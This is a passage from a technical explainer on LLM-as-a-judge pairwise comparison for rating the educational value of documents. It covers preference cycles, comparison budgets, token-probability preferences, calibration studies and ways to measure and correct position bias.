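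- For exercises, C is best, then A, then B.

A judge might prefer lesson A to lesson B for its clarity and exercises, B to C for its clarity and depth, and C to A for its depth and exercises. Each verdict is reasonable, but the preferences form a cycle, so no lesson is best overall. Broad criteria such as "educational value" make such cycles more likely because the judge can give weight to different qualities in different pairs.

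Random answers also produce cycles. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. A good judge should produce far fewer.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for cycles among triples of chatbots that answer the same instruction, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 shows significant non-transitivity in such rankings, and that researchers who tried six prompt templates achieved only limited improvement. Cycles may be more or less common among web documents than among chatbots. Scores always put A, B and C in a consistent order, so scores fitted to the comparisons must contradict at least one comparison in every cycle.

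### How many comparisons are enough

Comparing every pair of n documents takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. That is 45 for ten documents, 499,500 for a thousand, and about 106 billion for the 460,000 pages that the judge graded for FineWeb-Edu. Every project beyond a small case study therefore compares only a sample of the pairs.

If each of n documents takes part in k comparisons, the total is nk/2, which grows only in proportion to the number of documents. Cui and colleagues used seven comparisons per document, or 3,500 for a thousand documents, and found this was enough to rank their fine-tuning data stably. They showed each pair once, in random order. Showing each pair in both orders would double the total. They judged documents by their value for training a model to reason, including correctness and difficulty, so judging educational value may require a different number of comparisons.

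Xiong and colleagues found that with 10 to 15 comparisons per question, most of their judges reached about 95% of the correlation they had with 40. The studies they cite on human judges arrive at a similar figure, roughly 10 to 14 comparisons per item, though those studies measure the reliability of the scores, not their match with an outside standard.

Even a sparse design costs more than grading, because with seven comparisons per document the judge processes each text seven times instead of once. The total cost is still modest. Wettig and colleagues paid $2,820 to have GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs on four criteria, and Chen and colleagues paid $9,740 to have GPT-4o compare 300,000 pairs on educational value alone.

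QuRating goes to the other extreme and compares each document only once. Its 250,000 pairs come from 500,000 different documents, so the data cannot reveal a cycle. One comparison gives almost no information about where a document ranks among half a million. The method works because the small model learns from all the pairs together which features winning texts tend to have.

More comparisons reduce random error, but they can't make up for a judge that doesn't detect the quality being compared. On the first exam, the results from Gemma 3 27B, the weakest judge in the exam study, had a correlation of 0.158 with the true difficulty after five comparisons per question and 0.174 after 40.

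## Reading a preference from token probabilities

A model comparing two documents outputs the label "A" whether it barely prefers a page on fractions to one on volcanoes or strongly prefers it to spam. The probabilities it computes for the two labels just before it answers show how close the decision was.

### The formula

Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-probabilities of the labels "A" and "B" at the point where the judge answers. The probabilities themselves are $e^a$ and $e^b$. They usually sum to a little less than 1, because the model could also output something else. Dividing by their sum gives the preference probability, which is the probability of "A" given that the answer is one of the two labels:

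$$p = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}} = \sigma(a - b).$$

This is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model again. Solving for the difference gives the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b.$$

Only the gap between the two labels matters, so the raw logits work just as well.

Suppose $a = -0.51$ and $b = -1.61$. The probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, so $p$ = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The log-odds are 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of document A.

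The remaining 0.20 has gone to other tokens. Many models have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front of it, so part of it may belong to the same two answers:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "A" | 0.60 |
| "A" after a space | 0.06 |
| "B" | 0.20 |
| "B" after a space | 0.10 |
| "Option" | 0.03 |
| everything else | 0.01 |

Adding the probabilities of each letter's spellings gives 0.66 for A and 0.30 for B, so $p$ is 0.66/0.96, or about 0.69, and the log-odds fall to 0.79. The sum uses probabilities because adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities instead. Using only the bare letters would have overstated the preference here.

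"Option" is harder to handle, since either letter could follow it. One solution is to write the beginning of the answer for the model, so that the next token has to be the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this with small open models when they wanted an answer without any explanation. When the answer's format did not show where the verdict was, they used the last position where valid answers had more than half of the probability. If no position qualified, they counted the comparison as a tie.

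Rescaling also hides the labels' original total probability. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give $p$ = 0.75, but so do 0.006 and 0.002, and in that case the model was almost certainly about to write something else, such as a refusal. The total is therefore worth recording alongside $p$. Sometimes there is no answer to read. Content filters at OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure blocked some of Wettig and colleagues' queries, leaving about 4,300 of their 250,000 pairs without a label.

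The temperature is also worth recording because it changes how strong the judge's preference appears, though not which document it prefers. This setting divides all the logits before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the log-odds double, so a probability of 0.75 becomes 0.90, and at 2 they halve, so 0.75 becomes 0.63. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 1, as do the examples below.

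If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and the judge's probabilities followed it, $a - b$ would equal the difference between the two documents' scores. A single comparison would then show which document is better and by how much. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probabilities this way, in place of wins and losses. With many texts to rank, as few as 2% of the possible comparisons gave results similar to those from the full set.

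### Counting repeated answers instead

A developer without access to logits can ask the judge the same question many times and estimate $p$ as the share of "A" answers. If the judge answers "A" in 15 of 20 attempts, the estimate is 0.75. Wettig and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence this way.

The estimate is noisy. With $n$ independent answers, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

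$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.11 for 20 answers and a true $p$ of 0.5. The judge may be completely undecided and still give 13 or more of its 20 answers to one document. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take 2,500 answers per pair.

| True $p$ | Standard error | Average error | Chance that all 20 answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.088 | almost 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.3% |
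| 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.051 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 82% |

Counting answers works better for lopsided pairs, but it can't distinguish one lopsided pair from another. When all 20 answers are the same, the estimate is exactly 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite, whether the true probability is 0.98 or 0.9999. A single reading of the token probabilities has no sampling error and can distinguish these two cases, though the difference may not be meaningful.

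### What the 500-sample check shows

Garrod and colleagues tried both methods on 500 samples with GPT-4.1-mini, and the results differed by less than 0.03 on average. The methods should agree because repeated answers are drawn from the same probabilities that a single pass gives. Apart from chance, any difference must come from a mistake or mismatch, such as reading the wrong position, missing a common spelling or using a different temperature. The small difference is good evidence that there was no serious problem of this kind.

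The average difference was below 0.03, which is only possible if most of the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The single pass took a twentieth of the calls, so the comparison probably used about 20 answers to estimate each probability. If every pair had been a toss-up, those estimates would have missed the true value by 0.088 on average, even with both methods working perfectly. No more than about a third of the pairs could have been toss-ups, even if the judge had been completely certain about all the others.

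That is a lot of certainty for text that had already passed an educational filter. Most of the pairs may have been easy, or the judge may be overconfident. The check can't distinguish between these explanations because it only compares the judge with itself. If GPT-4.1-mini reliably preferred the lesson that attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the Sun, both methods would give a probability near 1 and agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer.

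### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can read all of its logits, so the single-pass method works with any model whose weights are downloadable. For a hosted model, the provider decides whether users can see token probabilities, so Garrod and colleagues could use the method with GPT-4.1-mini, but Wettig and colleagues could not use it with GPT-3.5-turbo. Developers have to check this for each model, and upgrading to a newer judge may mean giving up the method.

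Access can also be partial. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface listed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This rarely matters with two labels. If "B" is missing from the list and the 20th token has a probability of 0.0001, then "B" has at most 0.0001, and $p$ is practically 1. It matters more with many possible answers. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a grade from 1 to 99 without an explanation, the probabilities of the listed grades added up to only about 0.9.

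If a provider offers nothing, the developer can count repeated answers, or simply ask the judge to state a probability as a number.

### What does 0.8 mean?

A preference probability of 0.8 for document A could mean several things:

- The model would answer "A" in about 80% of repeated attempts.
- Document A is the better one in about 80% of the cases where the model gives this probability.
- About 80% of suitable people would choose document A.

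The first is true almost by definition when the answer is a single token sampled at a temperature of 1, and it describes only the model's behaviour. The other two are claims about the world, and only a comparison with outside judgements can support them.

Confidence in the majority's choice is easy to confuse with a forecast of the vote. Suppose that 60% of teachers prefer a lesson on fractions to a page on volcanoes, and that this figure is certain. The probability $p$ that the judge assigns to the lesson should then be 1 if it measures confidence in the majority's choice, and 0.6 if it forecasts the vote. The prompts for educational value specify neither, since they only instruct the judge to choose a text.

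### Do confident judges turn out to be right?

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Most tests of calibration use pairs of chatbot answers, and in these tests raw token probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared an LLM judge's token probabilities with its stated probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. For the stated probabilities, the judge answered the question "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?" with a number. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to A and shows how often A was the better answer.

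| Range of $p$ | Token probability, average | A was better | Stated probability, average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the token probabilities averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. Most token probabilities were near 0 or 1, so the middle rows probably rest on few pairs and may be mostly noise. Across the five rows, the gap between the probability and how often A was better averaged 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Landesberg suggests that making a model output a single letter puts nearly all the probability on that letter, right or wrong, while asking for a number produces an answer that reflects the model's uncertainty. The test used a quality score stored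 with each answer to decide which was better, so it is at best an indirect test of agreement with people.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, did use human preferences, with samples of 2,000 pairs and no ties. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping verdicts of similar confidence. They also measured how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. For this they used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for one of their judges, Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of answers:

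| Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.1% | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| RewardBench | 75.7% | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| Chatbot Arena | 75.1% | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.477 |

The stated confidences had the smaller calibration error, as in Landesberg's test, but they were useless for finding the mistakes. The token probabilities were moderately good at this. The two results are compatible, because a judge that reported 75% confidence in every verdict would be nearly perfectly calibrated here, yet its confidence would not help identify which verdicts were wrong.

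In Landesberg's test, the stated probabilities did separate good answers from bad, and did it better than the token probabilities. The judges were probably different, though. The question was also different, because the judge had to estimate the chance that A was better instead of giving a verdict with a confidence score. I wouldn't generalise from either result to a new judge without testing that judge.

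Badshah and colleagues found that averaging the token probabilities over both orders of the documents reduced the calibration error in most of the cases they tried, which included judges with up to 70 billion parameters. Some of the judges' overconfidence evidently comes from the order of the documents.

### Correcting overconfidence

If a judge's probabilities are too extreme, a developer can move them toward 0.5 by multiplying the log-odds by a constant β between 0 and 1. On Landesberg's pairs, a β of 0.15 would turn 0.98 into 0.64 and 0.03 into 0.37, not far from the 61% and 31% he observed. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that a similar correction works fairly well. In that study, judges scored two chatbot answers, and the gap between the scores was multiplied by β to give the log-odds. The researchers chose β by fitting it to human choices. The resulting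 probabilities roughly matched how often the judge agreed with people for most combinations of judge and dataset.

Fitting β requires human choices, so the corrected labels are no longer strictly zero-shot. The correction makes a wrong verdict less confident, but it can't change which document wins because β is positive.

Another option is to leave the probabilities unadjusted and accept only verdicts above a confidence threshold. Badshah and colleagues choose the threshold using pairs with human labels. To keep the error rate at or below 10%, they pick the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most 10% of the accepted verdicts. For example, if a threshold accepts 200 labelled pairs, no more than 19 verdicts may be wrong. In their tests, this kept the actual error rate between 9.7% and 9.9%.

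The guarantee holds on average, and only if new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones. A threshold set using chatbot answers has no guarantee on web pages, and one set using encyclopedia articles may fail on forum posts.

### Do the probabilities reflect disagreement among people?

The spread of a model's token probabilities tracks disagreement among human raters only weakly. Wang and colleagues took 961 comparisons from MT-Bench that several people had judged, and checked whether the model's probabilities were more spread out where the people disagreed more. For GPT-4o choosing between two answers directly, the rank correlation was 0.27. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.04, which is effectively no relation. Using the model's full distribution of verdicts instead of a single verdict brought it only a little closer to the human distribution on these pairs.

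Results with grades were more encouraging for some qualities. On another dataset, the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.36 for whether an answer was correct, but about zero for how complex or wordy it was. Educational value has elements of all three, so its correlation is hard to predict.

The models in these tests were not trained or instructed to predict how opinions would divide. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) describes a way to train model judges so that their distribution of verdicts matches the human one. This requires several human ratings of the same item, which few collections of web text have. Without such training, a model's probability of 0.6 is not an estimate that 60% of teachers would choose the page.

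### The whole distribution or the top answer

Even poorly calibrated probabilities can contain useful information that is lost if only the most likely answer is used. Wang and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o, and compared taking the most likely answer with averaging all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

The benefit is easiest to see with grades. Suppose a judge gives one page on fractions a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The likeliest grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With grades from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, the results on RewardBench were:

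| Judge | Accuracy, likeliest grade | Accuracy, average grade | Pairs tied on likeliest grade | Accuracy of average on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

This weakens one argument for comparing documents in pairs. Grades look coarse partly because people usually keep only the most probable grade. When Landesberg had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in 60% of 7,000 pairs. Asking it to compare the answers directly broke nearly all of the ties, but averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, might have broken many of them too. For Llama-3.1-8B, average grades were more accurate than direct choices, which reached 68.6% accuracy without reasoning and 74.2% with it. But GPT-4o did better with direct choices, at 90.5%.

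However, grade probabilities also reflect a bias toward round numbers that is unrelated to the quality of the text. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036, and the numbers next to it only 0.002.

With only two labels, $p$ and the top answer always favour the same document, so the probability can't improve the verdict of a single comparison. It can help when several comparisons are combined. If a judge prefers one document with a probability of 0.95 in one order and the other document with 0.55 after the swap, counting verdicts gives a tie, but the two probabilities together favour the first document. For Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning, using the probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.6%. For GPT-4o, whose verdicts depended less on the order, the gain was under one percentage point.

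### When the judge reasons first

So far the label has been the first thing that the judge outputs. If it writes out its reasoning first, the label's probability depends on what it happens to have written. Let $r$ be one possible chain of reasoning, $P(r)$ the probability that the model writes it, and $p_r$ the preference probability after that chain. The overall preference probability is

$$p = \sum_r P(r)\,p_r.$$

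Suppose that 70% of the chains favor the page on fractions and end with a $p_r$ of 0.98, while 30% favor the page on volcanoes and end with 0.03. Then $p$ = 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.03, or about 0.70. But a developer who reads the token probabilities after a single chain will see either 0.98 or 0.03, because the model has already written its conclusion and the label just repeats it.

A lower temperature doesn't solve this. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most likely token at every step, so it produces much the same chain each time. The answer looks stable only because the other chains are never sampled.

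Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, writing a brief explanation before the verdict cut the average standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002. They counted one label as 0 and the other as 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5 when both labels are equally likely.

Reasoning may still improve the verdict. The table shows how direct choices on MT-Bench changed. The squared error is the average squared difference between $p$ and the share of people who preferred the answer, so it penalises false certainty.

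| Judge | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Squared error, no reasoning | Squared error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.3% | 0.101 | 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 80.0% | 0.135 | 0.126 |

GPT-4o chose slightly better after writing an explanation, but its probabilities got worse. The weaker model improved on both measures, presumably because it gained more from reasoning than it lost to overconfidence. Both models date from 2024, and each wrote only one short explanation per comparison. Judges that reason at length may gain more. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of work on such judges, reports that extended reasoning has made them significantly more accurate and fairer.

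To get a usable probability from a reasoning judge, a developer has to sample several chains and average the results, which brings back the noise of repeated sampling. In the example with the fractions and volcanoes, 20 chains would give a standard error of about 0.10, hardly better than counting 20 one-word answers, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which chain the model writes. The survey mentions sampling several chains as a way to explore more of the possible judgements, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

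Sampling chains of reasoning also takes much more compute. Judging 200,000 pairs on one criterion, in both orders, takes 400,000 one-token answers. Sampling 20 chains for each judgment takes 8 million chains, each of which may be hundreds of tokens long. For labelling on that scale, a quick answer with an imperfect probability may be the better choice, and a developer could save the reasoning for a small sample of close pairs.

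## How strongly position affects the choice

Position bias is a tendency to choose the document in a particular position, whatever its content. For example, a judge might compare a page on fractions (A) with a page on volcanoes (B) and answer "A". If the developer swaps the two pages and the judge still answers "A", it has now chosen the page on volcanoes, although neither text has changed. Some judges show hardly any position bias, while others decide most pairs by position.

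### Bias, chance or the letter "A"

One contradictory pair of answers doesn't prove position bias. The judge may have been nearly undecided, and could also have changed its answer if asked again in the same order. Over many pairs, this kind of random error makes the judge pick whichever document comes first in both orders about as often as it picks whichever comes second in both. Position bias makes one of these outcomes more common.

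The judge may also be biased towards the letter "A" itself. In QuRating's prompt the first text is always "Option A", so swapping two documents also swaps their letters. A bias towards the letter therefore produces the same answers as a bias towards the first position. To tell the two apart, a developer must also run comparisons with the first document labelled "B".

Suppose the judge prefers the page on fractions by 0.5 in log-odds. Showing that page first adds 0.6 and showing it second subtracts 0.6, while labeling it "A" adds 0.3 and labeling it "B" subtracts 0.3.

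| Place of the fractions page | Its letter | Log-odds in its favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| second | B | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| first | B | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| second | A | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The usual test compares only the top two rows. Half the gap between them is 0.9, which is the effect of place plus the effect of the letter. Half the gap between the bottom two rows is 0.3, which is the effect of place minus the effect of the letter. The top two rows and either one of the bottom rows are enough to work out that place contributes 0.6 and the letter 0.3.

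The evidence is mixed on whether an option's letter or its place affects the choice more, and most of it comes from multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that removing the letters notably reduced the bias, and names the letters as a main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters with rare symbols, but the bias changed unpredictably from model to model. In pairwise judging, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that the letter mattered more for GPT-4o and the place more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

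Most studies of judges always give the same label to the document in a given position, so the position bias they report combines the effects of position and label. This combined measure is usually enough for filtering documents, because showing each pair in both orders exposes both effects at once.

### How to measure it

**The share of first-place choices** is the simplest measure of position bias. If every pair appears in both orders, a judge without position bias should choose the document shown first about half the time. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which covers 9,312 comparisons, the judges chose it 77.8% of the time. This measure can miss bias because opposite biases cancel out. For example, a judge that always chose the first of two history pages and the second of two science pages could still choose the first page 50% of the time overall.

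**Swap inconsistency** is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different document after the two swap positions. It would be 100% for the judge of history and science pages. But it doesn't show which position the judge favours, and it counts random error along with bias.

The two measures are more informative together. Let $F$ be the share of pairs on which the first place wins twice, and $S$ the share on which the second place wins twice. Without ties,

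$$\text{inconsistency} = F + S, \qquad \text{first-place share} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - S).$$

In *Who Judges Matters*, the verdicts from the two orders agreed on 44.6% of pairs, so $F + S$ is 0.554. The first-place share of 0.778 makes $F - S$ equal to 0.556. Allowing for rounding, and assuming that ties were rare, whichever document was shown first won both times in nearly every inconsistent pair. Random error would have split these pairs about equally between the first and second positions.

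Inconsistency also does not count shifts that leave the winner unchanged, such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the judge's probabilities in the two orders. The average squared gap was always smaller when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, even where the average gap was larger. Squaring gives the most weight to large gaps, so judges that reasoned first evidently had more extreme reversals.

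**A position term** measures the effect in log-odds. Let $d$ be the judge's preference for a document and $t$ the advantage of being shown first. The log-odds in favour of the document are $d + t$ when it comes first and $d - t$ when it comes second, so half the difference between them is $t$. If the judge gives the page on fractions a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and $t$ is about 0.90. The judge picks the same page both times, but it would choose the first of two equally good pages 71% of the time. $d$ and $t$ can't be separated if the judge sees the pages in only one order.

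A single position term applies the same shift to every pair. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 AI systems with a fixed rival and found that being shown first gave an advantage of 8.6 percentage points on average, but 25 points for one system. Some of this variation is expected, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability of 0.5 much more than one of 0.95.

When a judge is shown the same document twice, only the place or letter can favor one copy, but a judge that can declare a tie may do so simply because the texts are identical. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts. When they gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same place in both orders on 58 of them.

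### How large the effect is

The early work is about chatbot answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang et al., 2023) and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) showed that swapping the order of two answers could reverse a model's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2024) found that the effect depended strongly on how close the answers were in quality.

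Newer judges still differ widely in how much position affects their choices. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* The rate of inconsistent verdicts when the answers swapped positions was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated a position term, β, for each of three judges of news summaries. The term shifts the log-odds by 2β, and a negative value favours the second position. The last two columns count the pairs on which the same position won twice.

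| Judge | β | Shift in log-odds | Chance of choosing the first of two equal summaries, ties aside | First place twice | Second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 | 794 |

Neither study used educational documents. Brocai and Becker (2026) came closer in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They asked six fairly small judge models which of two school texts was easier for students to understand, and which of two essays by tenth-graders was better. They used 200 texts of each kind and showed every pair in both orders. In the table, "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

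| Judge | School texts, inconsistency | Close pairs | Far pairs | Inconsistent pairs won by first place | Essays, inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs won by first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 97% | 27% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 30% | 8% | 89% | 22% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16% | 27% | 3% | 89% | 17% | 2% |
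| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 43% | 4% | 99% | 16% | 86% |

Four of the six judges favoured the text shown first when comparing school texts, but the one shown second when comparing essays. GPT-4o-mini's bias also seems to change direction. It leaned towards the second news summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer can't assume that the bias measured on one task will be the same on another.

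There is little evidence on how strongly position affects GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in Edu-QuRating. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it chose the first answer more often than the second on 17 of 29 questions, which is well within chance. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, had it compare 100 famous short poems, and it gave contradictory answers on 39% of pairs. Famous poems are probably harder to rank than web pages, so the rate for educational documents could be much lower.

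Position sometimes has little effect on the choice. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, the human raters and the model judge each gave the same verdict before and after the options were swapped more than 90% of the time.

Grading documents one at a time doesn't fully avoid position bias, because a prompt that describes each grade still contains a list of options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the order of five grade descriptions so that each grade appeared equally often in each position. When grading stories, Gemma 3 27B chose the description listed last 29% of the time and the one listed first 14% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

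### How much random error can explain

Li offers a way to translate inconsistency into an error rate. Suppose that the judge must choose a document, and that it picks the worse one with probability ε in each order, independently. It contradicts itself when it is wrong in exactly one of the two orders, so

$$\text{inconsistency} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

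An inconsistency of 25.3% gives an error rate ε of about 0.15, and 44.4% gives 0.33. The formula reaches its maximum of 50% when the judge guesses at random, so no error rate can produce 76.2%.

However, Feng and colleagues allowed ties and counted a change from a tie to a win as inconsistent, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to their figures. Suppose instead that the judge chooses one document with probability $x$, the other with probability $y$ and a tie with probability $z$, regardless of order. Its two verdicts agree with probability $x^2 + y^2 + z^2$, which is at least one third, so random error alone can produce an inconsistency of at most 66.7%. Llama 3 8B's inconsistency is well above that too, so the order must have influenced its verdicts.

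The lower figures don't show that the other two judges were free of bias. A judge that was always right on 74.7% of pairs and always chose the first place on the rest would also have an inconsistency of 25.3%. Li therefore considers separate error rates, $\varepsilon_1$ when the better document comes first and $\varepsilon_2$ when it comes second. The inconsistency is then

$$\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_1).$$

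Error rates of 5% and 79% would give 76%, but so would many other combinations. Estimating the two rates separately requires comparing the same pairs repeatedly.

Even when the judge has to choose, the simple formula can be far off. Li estimated ε for GPT-4.1-mini on the poems from how far their win totals departed from those of a perfect ranking. The estimate was 0.13, which implies an inconsistency of 23%, but the observed rate was 39%. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the same error rate for every pair. If most contradictions involve poems of similar quality, they disturb the ranking much less than errors spread evenly over all pairs would.

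### Close pairs and long texts

A position term changes which document is more likely to be chosen only when it is larger than the preference between the two documents. With a term of 0.9, a preference of 0.5 becomes 1.4 in one order and −0.4 in the other, so the winner changes. A preference of 3 becomes 3.9 or 2.1, so the winner stays the same. Most reversals should therefore occur in close pairs, and every judge that Brocai and Becker tested on school texts fits this pattern.

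Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with 13 judges. Their easy pairs were answers from six models of clearly different ability, and their hard pairs were answers from a single model. From easy to hard pairs, swap inconsistency rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat. It rose from 15% to 33% for people, but different people saw the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between raters.

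A high overall inconsistency rate can therefore make a judge look worse than it is. Gemma 3 4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 78% of the school-text pairs, yet the ranking from its combined verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was far more consistent. The rate also depends on the documents. Two pages that have passed an educational filter are probably more often close in educational value than two random web pages, which would give position more influence.

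Long texts also seem to strengthen the bias, as Wettig and colleagues found with GPT-3.5-turbo. This can still happen with newer judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% in another. Feng and colleagues measured an inconsistency of only 50% for GPT-4o-mini on their hard pairs, even though they also counted changes to and from a tie as inconsistent.

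Length is probably not the only cause, since the long texts may also have been close in quality. In Brocai and Becker's test, the essay prompt was longer because it included the article the students had read, but most judges were about as consistent as they were with school texts. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-32B had lower rates than the two GPT models on the long texts, so the choice of judge matters too.

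### Telling the judge to ignore the order

QuRating told GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore the order of the documents, but the model still showed position bias. *GYROval* (2026) concludes from research on multiple-choice questions that telling a model the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step.

Reasoning can reduce the bias considerably, though. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answers to multiple-choice questions in each of the four positions and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap from 15.3 to 5.1 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but the gap for GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. Large models generally had smaller gaps than small ones, but not in every language.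 In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points with the same instruction.

A model may find the correct answer to a multiple-choice question by reasoning, but there may be no clear winner between two good lessons on fractions. When Feng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason longer about pairs of answers, its consistency improved only slightly. Having a judge write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers helped more, lowering the inconsistency by 16%.

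## Swapping the order and combining the answers

Developers usually counter position bias by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and combining the two answers. How they combine the answers has little effect on which document wins, but it can greatly change how confident the judge appears. This matters because some projects discard every pair on which the judge seems unsure.

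### Averaging the probabilities

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that document $i$ wins when it comes first and document $j$ comes second. In the other order, $p_{ji}$ is the probability that $j$ wins, so $i$ wins with probability $1 - p_{ji}$. The standard correction averages document $i$'s two chances:

$$q_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{ij} + 1 - p_{ji}).$$

The symmetrised preference for a page is the average of its probabilities of winning when it comes first and when it comes second. Suppose a page on fractions wins with probability 0.90 when it comes first, and a page on volcanoes wins with probability 0.40 when it comes first. The fractions page then wins with probability 0.60 when it comes second, so its symmetrised preference is ½(0.90 + 0.60) = 0.75.

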